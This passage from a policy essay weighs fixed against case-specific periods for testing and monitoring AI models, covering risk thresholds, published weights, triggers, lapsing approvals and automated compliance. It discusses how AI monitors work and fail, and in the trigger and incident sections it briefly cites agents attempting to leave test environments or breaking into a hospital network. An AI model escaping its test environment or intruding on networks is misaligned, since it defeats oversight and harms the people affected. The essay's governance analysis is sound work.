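The example also assumes that the analysts know the steps. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, classical assessment depends on identifying most failures in advance. The report calls this a poor fit for language models, which work in open-ended settings, have opaque reasoning and can fail in ways that hide their errors. It describes an adapted method in which assessors search systematically for hazards and trace how each could cause harm. They record their assumptions and produce bands of risk instead of single probabilities. Bands show the uncertainty more openly but are harder to turn into an assessment date. With a band from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 a year, the same regulator would get an interval between one and ten years.

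*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds gaps in earlier steps too. Methods for anticipating misuse are immature, and most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. The paper also distinguishes problems on which scientists disagree from those where companies haven't done what everyone agrees they should, and only the first kind gives a regulator reason to be patient.

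Monitoring methods are also unsettled. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards institute NIST, held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and reviewed 87 papers. Its report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), describes validated methods as nascent and lists the best monitoring frequency as an open question. It sorts monitoring into six categories, including whether a system still works as intended, whether it is secure and how it affects society. One interval is unlikely to suit all of these, since a security breach can happen in hours and a social effect may take years to appear.

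Gauci (2026) points out in *Monitoring AI Systems In Production* that the EU AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them. Yet according to his summary of the NIST report, there is no standard way to detect drift, meaning a gradual change in a system's performance, and no agreed definition of an incident. A regulator could hardly tell a developer to keep monitoring until drift is negligible if nobody agrees on how to measure it. Fixed periods suffer from the same problem, because without validated methods nobody can show that six months is better than four or nine. But a regulator can still enforce a fixed period that has a poor basis, whereas a case-specific period with a poor basis gives the regulator nothing to enforce.

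### Thresholds and principles

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider a similar choice between a precise measure and a reliable one. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm directly. For example, UK nuclear regulators treat the risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. A capability threshold limits what a model can do, and a compute threshold limits how much computing power is used to train it.

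The researchers consider risk thresholds the most principled of these, but estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the only basis for decisions. They want companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then to rely mainly on the capability thresholds. Computing power is a poor measure of risk, but developers can measure it early, so it can serve as a first filter. The researchers expect risk thresholds to prevent motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable, but they acknowledge that the thresholds also give companies a reason to produce artificially low risk estimates.

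The same approach could set periods. Analysts would use risk models to estimate how long to test or monitor AI models with a given capability, and the law would fix a period for each capability level. Errors in the risk models would still affect the periods, but the regulator could commission the analysis and apply the same result to every developer, so no developer could shorten its own period with an optimistic estimate.

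Risk thresholds also need their own period, as the UK limits have. Koessler and colleagues give an example of an AI threshold that has no period. It limits how much a system may raise the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.

Schuett and colleagues recommend that policymakers begin with broad principles, such as a duty to develop frontier AI safely, and that regulators and outside experts closely oversee how developers comply. They think the law should probably become more specific as knowledge improves. They base these views on seven assumptions, including that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. They accept that relying more on detailed rules might be better if these assumptions are wrong.

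Anthropic's experience supports part of this order, since the company loosened its first interval and buffer after struggling to apply them. It seems to have set the numbers before the science was ready. But Schuett and colleagues recommend combining principles with close oversight, and so far developers have mostly had principles without the oversight. California receives summaries of internal risk assessments but has no power to approve the schedule for submitting them. Where oversight is that weak, a broad duty to assess a model for an appropriate time in effect lets the company decide how long that is.

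Their proposal also allows some precise rules from the start, and a minimum period is a good candidate. It is easy to write, and a wrong number does limited damage if the law also requires more time for hazards that need it.

### One model, served or published

The two designs differ most when a developer can choose between serving a model from its own computers and publishing its weights. Suppose a new model has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in its first year, and the chance doubles every year as attackers learn its weaknesses and connect it to better tools. If the developer serves the model, it notices the increase and withdraws the model after two years. If it publishes the weights, people keep using copies for five years. The law allows a total risk of at most 1%.

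| | Served by the developer | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Risk in the first two years | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Risk for as long as people use the model | 0.3% | 3.1% |
| Result with a fixed modelling period of two years | Pass | Pass |
| Result with a period as long as people use the model | Pass | Fail |

The fixed period treats the two releases as equally safe, although one is ten times as dangerous as the other. The case-specific period accounts for the important difference, which is that the developer can end only one of the exposures, and it does not require any real forecasting.

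However, the developer writes the forecast. If the developer assumes that the risk stays at 0.1% a year, the five-year total is 0.5% and the published model passes. A regulator could not prove this assumption wrong on the day of release. The risk might even fall, because software companies repair the weaknesses that the model can exploit and attackers move to newer models. If the risk halved each year, the total would be only about 0.2%. The case-specific design gives the right answer here only if someone other than the developer chooses or checks the growth rate. A fixed rule could do nearly as well by setting two years for served models and a longer period for published ones, and by specifying the growth rate.

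The first row of the table is probably too favorable to the published model. Gailmard and colleagues point out that people who adapt a general-purpose model can damage its safety features, and with published weights anyone can do this. The developer also can't see what users ask the model to do.

Monitoring and reassessment therefore have much less value after a model's weights are published. If a developer reassesses a served model in month six and finds a dangerous ability, it can add safeguards or switch the model off. If the weights are published, it can warn potential victims and hold back the next model, which is useful but doesn't remove the hazard. Nearly all the protection has to come from the test period, and no feasible number of clean tests can rule out a rare catastrophe (see "How much testing shows that a failure is rare"). A developer would need another kind of evidence, such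 as tests showing that the model lacks the dangerous ability even after experts have tried to train it in.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by experts from Chinese and foreign institutions, similarly recommends that developers guard against widespread, hard-to-reverse harms by looking for dangerous capabilities before deployment, setting thresholds in advance, and keeping the option of rolling a system back or shutting it down. A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer roll it back or shut it down. Serving the model for a year before publishing the weights would keep that option open for the year and show the developer many of the ways people try to misuse the model, but not what they could do by retraining it.

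A monitoring rule could also encourage developers to publish their models if it requires close monitoring for as long as they serve a model but little once copies are out of their control. The EU's Code partly has this weakness, because withdrawing a model ends the duty to monitor it.

### A minimum period with triggers

A law could combine fixed and case-specific periods by setting a minimum that evidence can lengthen. For example, it could require 60 days of testing before release, and more if the tests find a listed capability. After release, it could require a new assessment every six months, or sooner after an incident. The EU's Code already has this post-release rule for the most capable models, with exceptions. A developer could not use an optimistic analysis to test for less than 60 days before release, but it would still have a reason to avoid finding a listed capability.

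*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends a similar mixture for monitoring. Organisations would monitor each system from deployment to retirement, with more frequent and detailed monitoring for riskier systems. They would recalibrate alert thresholds at set intervals, such as monthly or quarterly, and also after events such as a model update. The set intervals are only a backstop, but they are sensible here because people tend to put off recalibration.

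Triggers fail if nobody notices the event. Developers took as long as six months or more to notice some of the AI agent breaches of 2026, and many organisations have no plan for monitoring. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after deployment. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

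More frequent checks raise the chance of a false alarm. If a monitor checks a model every week and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 41%. With daily checks it is 97%. Developers who face a full reassessment after every alarm will want less sensitive monitors. Some statistical methods limit the total chance of a false alarm however often the model is checked. *CENTRY* describes one, prediction-powered risk monitoring, which combines many computer-generated labels with a few that people have checked. It uses them to calculate a lower bound on the system's risk and raises an alarm when this bound is too high.

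If a system has never failed, its lower bound is zero, however dangerous it may be. The method is therefore useful for triggers based on common early failures, such as attempts to leave a test environment, but nearly useless for catastrophes themselves. According to *CENTRY*, existing monitors also don't identify whether the data, the hardware or the model caused an alarm, so a reassessment would have to begin by finding the cause.

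Incident reports from outside the company could supply more triggers. Gailmard and colleagues propose mandatory reports for narrowly defined severe events and voluntary reports for the rest, since a broad reporting duty could overwhelm the regulator with poor information. For this proposal to help with tail risks, the mandatory reports would have to cover near misses, such as an agent breaking into a hospital's network without doing damage.

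### Approval that lapses unless renewed

A law could instead approve a model for a limited time, such as a year, after which the developer would have to stop offering it unless the regulator renewed the approval. The developer would have to show that the model is still safe enough, whereas under a trigger the model stays in use until someone shows that something is wrong. A missed warning would therefore not keep the model on the market indefinitely.

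The regulator's workload would be heavy. If a review took 11 weeks, as METR's investigation of Anthropic did, a developer with a six-month approval would have to apply by week 15, so the evidence for renewal would cover little more than half of the period. A longer approval would reduce the burden but give problems more time to go unnoticed. The law also has to specify what happens when the regulator is late. If approval continues automatically, an understaffed regulator will end up renewing approvals without reviewing them. If approval lapses, users could lose a safe model because the regulator was short of staff.

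Renewal could be much lighter for a model that hasn't changed and has a clean record, but that record should cover attackers and new tools as well as the model. If approval for published weights lapsed, the regulator could require commercial services to stop running the model and websites to stop distributing it, but it couldn't reach private copies. Approval to publish weights is in practice permanent, so a regulator should judge the application as if it could never revoke approval.

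### Cheaper monitoring through automation

The cost of long assessment periods may fall if, as O'Keefe and Frazier expect, AI systems take over much of the work of complying with regulation, including running evaluations, compiling reports and watching for incidents. The two lawyers describe themselves as being on opposite sides of the debate over how strictly to regulate AI, but both think automation makes the trade-off between safety and innovation less severe. Automation would particularly help smaller companies, which can less easily afford compliance staff.

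One proposal is to use "automatability triggers", under which a regulation takes effect only once AI can do the compliance work below a set cost. For monitoring periods, a law could require yearly checks now and continuous checks once software can do them cheaply. This would answer much of the complaint that fixed periods burden low-risk products, since an extra year of automated monitoring might cost very little.

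A rule that takes effect only once automation has made compliance cheap might not be in force while the hazard is growing, because the same progress that makes AI good at compliance could also make it more dangerous, and perhaps sooner. This delay seems acceptable for rules about minor harms but hard to justify for tail risks, where a single failure before the rule takes effect could outweigh all the savings.

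Automation also doesn't reduce some costs, as O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge. Under a fixed 60-day waiting period, the largest cost to a developer may be the delay, which faster testing doesn't shorten. Automation would help more with case-specific test periods, because a developer that could finish its safety argument in ten days would be free to proceed. The regulator might not be able to keep up, though, and O'Keefe and Frazier say that automated compliance works best when regulators responsibly automate their own work too.

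Cheap monitoring can also be unreliable. Anthropic's after-the-fact monitors missed the incident that worried the company most. If many companies used similar AI monitors, the monitors could all miss the same kind of failure, and running them for ten years instead of one would not help. A rule that extends monitoring because it has become cheap should also require people to check a sample of the activity the monitors did not flag.
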